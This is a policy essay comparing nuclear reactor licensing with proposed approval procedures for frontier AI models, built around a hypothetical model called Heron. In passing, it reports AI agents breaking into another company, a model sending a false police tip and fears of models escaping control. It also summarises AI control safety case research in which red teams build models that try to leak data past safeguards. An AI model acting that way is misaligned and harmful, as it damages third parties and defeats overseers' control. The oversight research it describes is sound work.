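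Two House bills date from July. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The other bill came after OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company that month. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

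The most detailed plan from inside the industry is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It outlines five principles for legislation. Amodei rejects a general pause but would let the government block the training and release of models.

| Proposal | Main powers and duties | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban on superintelligence, a pause, then federal approval | The model stays unreleased |
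| Amodei's principles | Risk assessments, compulsory testing, power to block | The company can release a tested model |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block | The company can release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and transparency reports | The company can release the model |
| "Kill switch" bill | Power to shut down or restrict models | The model stays in use |

None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

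### Amodei's plan and the four questions

Amodei's principles are the most specific about what independent experts may see. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Sensitive information would go to independent evaluators, regulators or both. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with what Amodei calls "roughly employee-like access".

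An embedded evaluator gets far better access than any intervenor in a reactor case. C-10, the local group at Seabrook, could read secret documents relevant to one admitted contention. An embedded evaluator could presumably look around, talk to engineers and notice something that nobody had thought to put in a document. Anthropic has already started working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

Current proposals for approving AI models offer the public much less than reactor approval does. In Stanton's account, only officials, licensed testers and embedded evaluators have a defined role. A member of the public who doubted the safety case could write to any of them, but none would have to reply. Amodei wants the public to have detailed risk analyses, and thinks publishing them improves oversight. The British comments process for reactors goes further, because the company also has to respond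 to comments from people who read its documents.

Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. That could be the start of a public procedure, depending on who is allowed to use it. A developer whose model is blocked will want a hearing, with reasons and a right of appeal. Someone who thinks the government should have blocked a model and didn't may have no way to start the process. In reactor licensing, the applicant is always a party, while everyone else has to qualify. The Supreme Court's ruling on the Texas storage site showed how much that status matters. If Congress writes only the developer's rights into an AI law, courts will hear complaints that the regulator was too strict, but very few that it was too lenient.

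An AI law could follow GDA by charging developers for the review while the agency chose the testers. If developers instead hired their own testers from a licensed list, testers who wanted more work would have a reason to be lenient.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a different proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. This is close to a safety case, since the developer has to make the argument. But somebody has to judge the proof, and if only rival laboratories and a few officials see it, everyone else will have to take their word for it.

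### What Sanders and Casar's agency would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors (Sanders and Casar), proposes a much stronger regulator, a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. An advisory board of AI experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice. Breaking the ban would carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

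The proposal takes its penalty from nuclear law but, at least in the summary, none of that law's public procedures. Its advisory board resembles the NRC's panel of outside experts. The board would help the agency find technical mistakes, but it wouldn't replace hearing from people who might be harmed.

The public would probably have some say in the rules, because American agencies must normally invite comments before they adopt substantive rules. Someone could then argue that every safety case should cover attacks on hospitals. But that person might have no chance to object that a particular company's safety case covers those attacks badly, which is the kind of objection that contested hearings and Canadian hearings are meant to test. The new agency would have to set up its own model review process, so it could add a comment period or a hearing even if Congress did not require one.

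Campaign groups have not made this a priority either. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards set by the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also signed, published the letter (ARI 2026). The coalition complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do, and asked for compulsory evaluations that are independent and transparent. Transparent evaluations would give the public information, but the coalition did not ask for a right to comment on a model before release, a hearing, or money for outside critics. It described its requests as a minimum, so it might well support all three.

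Neither Amodei's principles, as reported, nor Sanders and Casar's summary includes a British-style comments process or Canadian-style funding for participants. Applying those procedures to AI is an inference from how they work for reactors, and Amodei, Sanders and Casar might not accept it.

### What companies already have to publish

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such laws can help outsiders in some ways but not others, as California's SB 53 shows.

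Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and describing how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

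The Californian report is much less useful to a critic because a company can publish it on the same day as the model. The public may therefore first read the argument for releasing the model when millions of people are already using it. In GDA, people can read the company's submissions for a year or more while the regulators are still assessing the design. Publishing the Californian report even a few weeks before the model would let an outside expert point out an error before release.

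SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets, and anything that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, from the documents it publishes. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can. This is roughly the British arrangement, and it shares the weakness that outsiders have no quick way to dispute a redaction.

California gives members of the public one formal role by letting them report critical safety incidents directly to the emergency services office. Such reports could be valuable because the owner of a hacked website may notice an attack before the developer does, but they usually come after something has gone wrong.

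The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each model in this category, and publish a summary of it only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. With some exceptions, all providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data.

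Here too, a company doesn't need permission to release a model, and the public has no right to a hearing before release. A business that builds its own product on someone else's model can formally complain that the provider has broken the rules, which is sensible because such businesses know the model well. A hospital or town council that expects to be harmed by the model's misuse has no equivalent right before release.

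### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report his argument that testing, audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs, which a giant company with one family of models can absorb but a small company making custom models for businesses can't. By this argument, Amodei's rules would protect Anthropic from competition.

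The worry is reasonable, because established companies in many industries have supported rules that their smaller rivals could not afford. But much depends on where the law draws the line. Amodei's principles are about frontier models, and most custom models would not come close to qualifying. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a law can exempt start-ups fairly easily. Such an exemption could, however, miss smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates.

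People who distrust the big laboratories for other reasons share some of this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) says Trump is wrong that no regulation is needed, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture when it asks for regulation.

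If capture is the danger, that is a good reason to let more people into the process. A start-up could tell the regulator that a proposed test cost $5 million and found nothing a cheaper one would miss, and a university researcher could say that the cheaper test was useless. When the regulator hears only from the companies it regulates, nobody has much reason to make either point. Hearings would not remove large companies' advantage, because their suppliers and allies can turn up too, as they did at Darlington.

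*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue the company that made it. The EU's new strict rules on product liability start on 9 December. Liability gives outsiders real power, including the power to obtain documents, and it doesn't delay a release, but someone has to be hurt first. It works tolerably when a chatbot gives one person bad medical advice, and very badly when a disaster is so large that no company could pay for the damage.

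### Whether there is time for the public

Supporters of rapid development also worry about China. Trump wants to keep the United States ahead of foreign competitors, and any procedure that holds up an American model might help them. Amodei would combine regulation at home with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and the theft of model weights. If those controls work, American companies could go a little slower without losing their lead. It is hard to say how much slower, and nobody can be sure the controls will work.

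The companies have already accepted some delay. Amodei proposes a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for that kind of research. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. A month for public comments is not long by comparison, and it need not add a month of delay if it runs during a wait the company has to observe anyway.

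### Whether expert testing is enough

Another objection is that the public has little to add once good experts have tested a model. The British evidence on reactors partly supports this, since hardly any outside comments changed a safety finding and many people commented on subjects outside the assessment. An AI consultation would attract many comments about jobs, copyright and whether AI should exist. Embedded evaluators would know far more about the model than the people commenting.

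A safety case for an AI model would rest partly on claims about the world outside the laboratory. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and argues that this is safe because the affected organisations have had 30 days to install fixes. Testers can confirm how good the model is, but no amount of testing it would reveal that a rural hospital usually takes six months to install them. The person who runs the hospital's computers could tell the regulator that, and it might change the decision.

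Experts inside a company can also come to share its assumptions, as defenders of American hearings say of the NRC's staff. The company's experts may also be bound to keep quiet about their concerns. VandeHei and Allen write that their outlet reported just before Thanksgiving that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. The public learned of these doubts from journalists. An approval process that gave critics a right to relevant documents might also have revealed the reasons for the doubts.

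The argument for relying on experts works well against long, open-ended hearings on every issue, but less well against a short comment period on a published safety case, with a duty to answer specific objections.

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

With no approval decision to challenge, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The groups were Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Public Citizen and the Alliance had also signed the September letter to the Senate.

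The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they say are unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
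- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that might slip out of the control of the companies that made them.

The evidence in the opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes mostly from news reports and public statements by the companies and their leaders. The groups cite the July break-in, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are striking, but they are very different from the evidence in a safety case. The groups had no application to read, whereas an intervenor at the NRC can point to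 a page of the application and say what is wrong with it.

They also have to show that the companies' conduct has harmed them. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. A law that created an approval process could specify who may object, so that objectors would not have to show harm.

The breadth of the request is another problem. The Turkey Point board had only four chemicals to consider, while the groups are asking a single state court to stop the most advanced work of five large companies. A judge who thought that one model needed better safeguards might hesitate to go that far. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response, and no court had ruled on the claims.

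A narrower request may have a better chance. Florida was already suing OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT when, in September, it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. The timing doesn't prove that the filing caused the pause.

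Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies may therefore be sued whether they compete without limits, as in the nonprofits' suit, or agree on limits among themselves. A statute could set a common pace and let outsiders object to a particular model, which neither lawsuit can do.

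## How each procedure would handle the release of one AI model

Suppose a developer has just finished training Heron, a frontier AI model that would run a company's software with little supervision. The developer wants a regulator to approve its release within 90 days, the longest wait Dario Amodei has suggested before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The developer, the model and the people in this example are imaginary.

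The developer's safety case includes the claim that Heron could not damage a waterworks, even if a criminal told it to. The evidence is a set of tests on simulations of recent control equipment. An engineer at a small water company reads this and is worried, because the company's pumps run on twenty-year-old controllers that accept commands from anyone who can reach them. The engineer suspects that Heron would find those much easier to attack. C-10 made the same kind of argument about the concrete at Seabrook when it said the tests did not represent what was happening in the plant.

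### What the developer would submit

AI researchers have written sample safety cases that show what such a submission might contain. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent used inside the company that made it. The company wants to show that the agent won't leak sensitive information. Its evidence comes from a red team, testers who play the attacker. They build models that deliberately try to leak data past the company's safeguards in a test environment that imitates the agent's real one. The argument rests on three claims: the red team brought out the model's full capabilities, the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and the company was cautious in estimating the probability of a leak from the test results.

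*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) covers misuse by customers. In its example, testers estimate how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards. The developer uses that estimate to calculate how much the safeguards would deter attackers, and keeps monitoring the risk after release.

Both papers describe hypothetical developers, so they show the format but not how a regulator would react. They still help an outsider see where an argument might be weak. The water engineer doubts that results from a test environment will hold in real use, and one of the first paper's three claims is that they will. Some outsiders know a great deal about the places where people will use the model, though few know much about red teams.

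Governments have also tested models before release, but they haven't always published the results by then. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and how well the safeguards held up. Anthropic released the model on 22 October. The institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November, so someone like the water engineer couldn't have read the findings until the model had been on sale for four weeks.

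### The British procedure in 90 days

A full GDA takes about 48 months on the regulators' indicative timetable. To fit it into 90 days, the regulators would have to do each month's work in a little less than two days.

| Part of the process | Usual length | Scaled to a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, agreeing the scope | 12 months | 22.5 days |
| Step 2, the fundamentals | 12 months | 22.5 days |
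| Step 3, the detailed evidence | 24 months | 45 days |
| Company's reply to a comment | 30 days | Just under 2 days |
| Consultation on preliminary findings | Up to 12 weeks | About 5 days |
| Time between the last comments and the end | About 4 months | 7.5 days |

Some of this looks workable. The comment period would open with Step 2, on day 23, and close 7.5 days before the end, so the engineer would have 60 days to write to the developer. A well-staffed developer could probably answer most questions in two days.

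The problem with this procedure would be its short consultation. The Environment Agency aims to open the consultation 12 to 15 months into Step 3, which would be between day 67 and day 73. The engineer would then have about five days, possibly including a weekend, to read the regulator's provisional findings and explain what was wrong with them.

Keeping the usual lengths of time wouldn't work either. A twelve-week consultation would take 84 of the 90 days. With 30 days for each reply, the third would arrive on the day of the decision, even if comments opened on the first day and the engineer answered each reply at once. The regulators keep four months for using the last comments, which is longer than the whole review, so comments would have to close a month before the developer applied.

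In either version the developer replies to the engineer, but the reply may not answer the question. For example, the developer might say, correctly, that the simulator follows current industry standards. The regulator would see the exchange and could pursue the question, but would not have to tell the engineer whether it had.

### The Canadian procedure in 90 days

Canada's procedure suits the engineer's objection well. A commissioner could ask the developer's head of testing whether any of the simulated controllers were twenty years old, and get an answer in public. If the developer sent somebody who didn't know, the engineer could ask the Commission to summon the person who did. The CNSC rules allow this if the participant explains why that witness is the right one and the witness receives the summons at least seven days beforehand.

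The rules also require 60 days' public notice. If the regulator gave notice on the day the developer applied, the earliest hearing would be on day 60. The regulator's staff would have to file their assessment by day 30, so they would have a month to test Heron and write up the results. In a 2005 publication, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission said it typically took up to six weeks to decide after a hearing closed. If the hearing closed on day 60, that would mean a decision by day 102. At Darlington the Commission took between two and three months.

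That timetable does not include time to award funding. If the regulator offered money on the first day and gave groups two weeks to apply, applications would close on day 14. The CNSC normally decides within 45 working days, or nine weeks, so the groups would have their awards by day 77. If they then had 30 days to study the safety case and filed their submissions 30 days before speaking, they would speak on day 137. The decision would come around day 179, almost twice the time available.

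The Darlington application took about two and a half years. Scaling that down to about three months, so that each month became three days, would make some steps oddly short. The public notice would last six days, the committee would choose whom to fund in another six, and the five-day hearing would take half a day.

The Commission's rules let it change any procedure to make a case quicker and less formal, as far as fairness permits, and a panel of one member can hold a hearing. A single commissioner could hear the water engineer by video in the fifth week. But fairness would still require giving the engineer enough time to read the staff's assessment, and a smaller panel wouldn't shorten that time.

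### The American procedure in 90 days

The new American rule on contested hearings sets a target of 262 days for even the most complex cases. The deadlines for the petition and the board's two decisions take up 230 of those days, which leaves 32 for the other side to answer the petition and for the petitioner to reply.

| Stage | Most complex cases | Scaled to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the application and filing a petition | 60 days | 21 days |
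| Answers and the petitioner's reply | 32 days | 11 days |
| Board decides whether to hear the case | 35 days | 12 days |
| Evidence and ruling | 135 days | 46 days |

If the procedure ran to its full length, the two sides would still be exchanging papers about whether to hold a hearing when the 90 days ran out. Even the fastest track, which the NRC uses for some small increases in a reactor's power, has a target of at least 147 days.

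On the scaled schedule, the water company would have three weeks to read the safety case, find an expert on AI testing and write a contention. The board would then have 46 days to hear evidence and rule. This stage usually took nine months or more under the old rules, and no board has yet shown that it can finish a hearing in six or seven weeks. Gayed reports that the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, has said hearings can now begin "within a matter of weeks" once a board admits a contention.

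If the case did get that far, the engineer would get more from it than from either of the other procedures, because the developer would have to disclose its test records and the judges would have to rule on whether the simulator was good enough.

One American procedure would fit into 90 days at its normal length. The NRC holds a compulsory public meeting about 30 days after it accepts an application and then takes written comments for two weeks, so the process would be over by about day 44. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Mandates Hearings for All Reactor Licenses*, the NRC will transcribe the meeting, and the staff and the applicant will normally speak for up to an hour between them before the public begins. The water engineer would have five minutes, which is long enough to say that the controllers are old. The regulator's testers could still act on this if they were listening, but nobody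 would have to give the engineer a ruling.

### What more staff can speed up

A developer can answer questions faster by assigning more people. Gayed reports that the NRC expects its new rule to cut an applicant's work in a contested proceeding from 3,925 hours to 3,025. Twenty people working full time could do 3,025 hours of work in about four weeks. A regulator can hire more testers and rent more computers, and judges can write faster if they have no other cases. Some tests are harder to speed up. For example, testing whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work may require watching them in a laboratory for several weeks.

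Outsiders can't speed up in the same way. The water engineer has a full-time job, and the engineer's employer will want to approve any comments about weaknesses in its equipment. A town council that meets once a month could miss a three-week deadline. The people with the most useful knowledge may also not follow AI news, so they may not hear about the review in time to respond.

AI models can shorten the reading a great deal. The engineer could ask one to go through a thousand-page safety case overnight and list every passage about industrial equipment, though the engineer might prefer not to use a model made by the developer under review. The managers would still have to agree on what to say, and the engineer would still have to check that the model had interpreted the tests correctly.

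Testing, drafting and replying can therefore take less time if somebody pays for more effort. But participants need a minimum amount of time to learn of the review, read the documents and agree on a response, and this is much the same for an AI model as for a reactor. Four weeks seems about the least that would give a small organisation a fair chance to respond. That is nearly a third of the 90 days, but only about 2% of a full GDA.

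### How AI models differ from reactors

Another difficulty in borrowing from reactor approval is that the regulators in a GDA assess a particular version of the design, called the Design Reference Point. The design can still change, but the company must record the changes and keep a list of the latest version of every document. The Environment Agency warns that a review can take longer if the design changes during it.

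Developers change AI models much more often. They may retrain a model, give it new tools or adjust its instructions, and any of these could affect its behaviour. If the developer updated Heron every 60 days, it would have a new version ready before the regulator had approved the old one. A regulator could require the same record of versions as in GDA, so that commenters would at least know which version they were commenting on. Deciding which changes need a new review is harder, because a developer often can't say in advance what a month of extra training will do, whereas an engineer can usually explain why a new valve won't affect the control room.

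American boards admit a reactor's neighbours fairly readily, and British regulators try to reach them. Heron has no site, and an attack on the waterworks might come from another continent, through a copy running in a third country. The Canadian rule would suit Heron better because it admits people with useful expertise or information as well as those with an interest in the matter. The regulator would still have to look for such people, perhaps by writing to water companies, hospitals and banks when a safety case discusses attacks on them.

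Nuclear regulators have also had decades to work out their standards. A petitioner can say that a reactor's flood wall is lower than the regulations require, and a board can check. There is much less agreement about how good an AI model must be at attacking a waterworks before it is too dangerous to sell. American boards normally refuse to hear arguments that a rule is too weak, but for AI the main argument might well be over what the rule should be. British regulators have a more flexible test, under which the company must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. But to apply it, regulators need some idea of what good practice is, and AI developers are still working that out.

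The last difference is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy the model. If someone steals Heron's weights, or the developer publishes them, the regulator's conditions will not bind whoever uses the copies. A nuclear regulator can stop construction at a hold point and be fairly sure that nobody will operate that reactor somewhere else.

As long as the developer keeps the only copies, though, the regulator could order it to switch Heron off for everyone that afternoon. Customers would complain, but nobody would have to abandon a building that cost billions. A regulator that can withdraw a model can reasonably approve it on less evidence, but should ask for more if the developer plans to publish the weights.

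### Assess the methods once, then the changes

Heron's safety case would probably share much with the one for the developer's previous model, including many of the tests, the security and the system for monitoring customers. A regulator could assess these once, with a twelve-week consultation, and then ask what had changed for each new model. The water engineer could point out in that first review that the simulator left out older equipment, and the developer would have months to add some.

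GDA already works a little like this. A company can use material from a foreign licence if it explains what that material covered and which rules it had to meet. Once ONR has accepted a design, it does not reassess the same parts of the safety case for every site.

The United States adopted a similar idea in October 2026. The Departments of Energy and War can authorise demonstration reactors, and *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission draw on those authorisations when it reviews a commercial reactor of the same design. The rule took effect on 25 November, according to Morgan Lewis. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The agency received 136 comments on its proposal and responded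 by clarifying that applicants are still responsible for meeting every requirement.

The main weakness is that the developer would write the list of differences, and might describe Heron as the old model with better training, even though that training is what made it good at attacking waterworks. The regulator could run its own short set of tests on every new model and require a full review if it scored much higher than the old model. The list should cover what the model can do as well as how the developer built it, because two models built in almost the same way can have very different abilities.

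### Pay the outside reviewers in advance

Canada's funding process takes too long for a 90-day review because the regulator starts the process over for each application. It could instead choose and pay a group of reviewers for, say, three years. They would sign confidentiality agreements and learn how to use the developers' systems before any application arrived, so they could start reading the Heron application the day the developer submitted it.

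The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a long-standing example of such a group, although its members advise the regulator rather than represent critics. In November 2026 the agency decided to focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, such as those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC said this would help it meet the President's deadlines, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

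The change has a sensible rationale, because a committee that reviews routine matters has less time for difficult ones. But it also shows that a regulator in a hurry may narrow what its independent reviewers examine. An AI law could prevent this by letting the reviewers choose their own subjects and fixing their budget for several years. The NRC's wording would do less harm if an AI regulator copied it, since almost every frontier model is novel in some way.

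Reviewers in a permanent group may start to think like the developers and officials after three years of meetings with the same people, and they may never have visited a waterworks. Some of the money should therefore stay available for newcomers. The regulator could let the group make small grants within a few days, enough to pay the water engineer's company for a week of the engineer's time. These grants would be more generous than Canada's, which don't cover salaries.

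### Approve the model, but with conditions

A regulator that has run out of time has options between approving Heron and refusing it. It could copy Britain's interim approvals, or the Assessment Findings that become conditions of a later permit.

The regulator might approve Heron for ordinary office work but forbid connecting it to industrial control equipment until the developer had tested older controllers. This would give the water engineer the test without delaying most of the developer's sales. The regulator could also limit the number of customers at first, so that it learned about problems while they were still small.

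This depends on whether the conditions work. A software block on industrial equipment is useful only if customers can't easily get round it, so the developer would have to show that they can't. The regulator might also use conditions to avoid an awkward refusal. British regulators limit that danger by leaving issues as Assessment Findings only if the generic case is already good enough, and an AI regulator should do the same. If Heron could help a beginner make a biological weapon, a promise to fix this after release would be worthless.

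Outsiders also need a part in what happens after approval. At Darlington, once OPG had its licence, the critics had no formal say in whether it had answered their questions. The AI regulator could publish the new test results and take comments for two weeks before lifting a condition. A longer deadline would do little harm here, because Heron would already be on sale for all other uses.

### Send only a few disputes to judges

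A full contested case doesn't fit into 90 days, but a board might be able to settle a few specific questions, though not one as broad as whether Heron is safe. It could consider, for example, whether the simulated controllers represented the equipment that small water companies use. That question is factual, it matters to the decision, and two experts could exchange written evidence about it within a fortnight.

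The board could have one lawyer and two technical experts, as NRC boards normally do, and work mostly on paper. It should have no other duties during the 90 days, so that it can concentrate on the case. The NRC cited its licensing boards' experience and their ability to concentrate on hearings when it kept them in charge of contested cases.

The developer would have little trouble paying its share of a contested case. According to Gayed, the NRC expects applicants, petitioners and the agency together to spend $46.5 million a year on contested cases under the new rule, down from $59.9 million. If that covers the 15 cases a year in which the agency expects hearing requests, the average is about $3 million per case. A water company would find its share much harder to pay, so a petitioner with a good question should be able to borrow an expert from the standing group.

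Choosing which questions the judges hear is difficult. A limit of three could exclude an important one. The regulator could leave out questions that embarrassed it, and objectors might pick questions for publicity. It seems fairest to let the board choose from a public list and explain in a sentence why it turned down each of the others. The regulator would still have to answer those in its decision.

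### One possible timetable

These four adaptations can fit together. The lengths below are suggestions, and no regulator has tried them.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the application | The regulator assesses the developer's methods, holds a twelve-week consultation on them and funds the standing reviewers |
| 0 | The developer submits Heron's safety case, lists what has changed since the last model and publishes a redacted version; comments open |
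| 28 | Comments close |
| 38 | The developer's last replies and the standing reviewers' reports are due |
| 42 | The regulator publishes its provisional findings and invites responses |
| 49 | The board chooses up to three disputed questions |
| 63 | Responses to the findings close; written evidence for the board is due |
| 77 | The board rules |
| 90 | The regulator decides, with reasons, any conditions and a line on what each substantive comment changed |

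The water engineer would write to the developer in the first month and receive an answer by day 38. If the answer was evasive, the engineer could ask the board to take up the question and might have a ruling by day 77. The public would have 28 days to review the safety case and 21 days to review the provisional findings, while the testers kept working.

Three weeks is a quarter of the time the Environment Agency allows for responses to its findings on a reactor, and six weeks is not long for the regulator to reach any findings. If its testers found something alarming on day 70, outsiders could not comment on it before the decision unless the regulator could extend the review.

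The timetable also depends on the developer submitting a finished model. An AI regulator could hold a readiness review before day 0, as British regulators do before Steps 2 and 3. If the developer then retrained Heron on day 50, the regulator would have to pause the timetable and publish what had changed, because the comments made so far would be about a version that would not be released.
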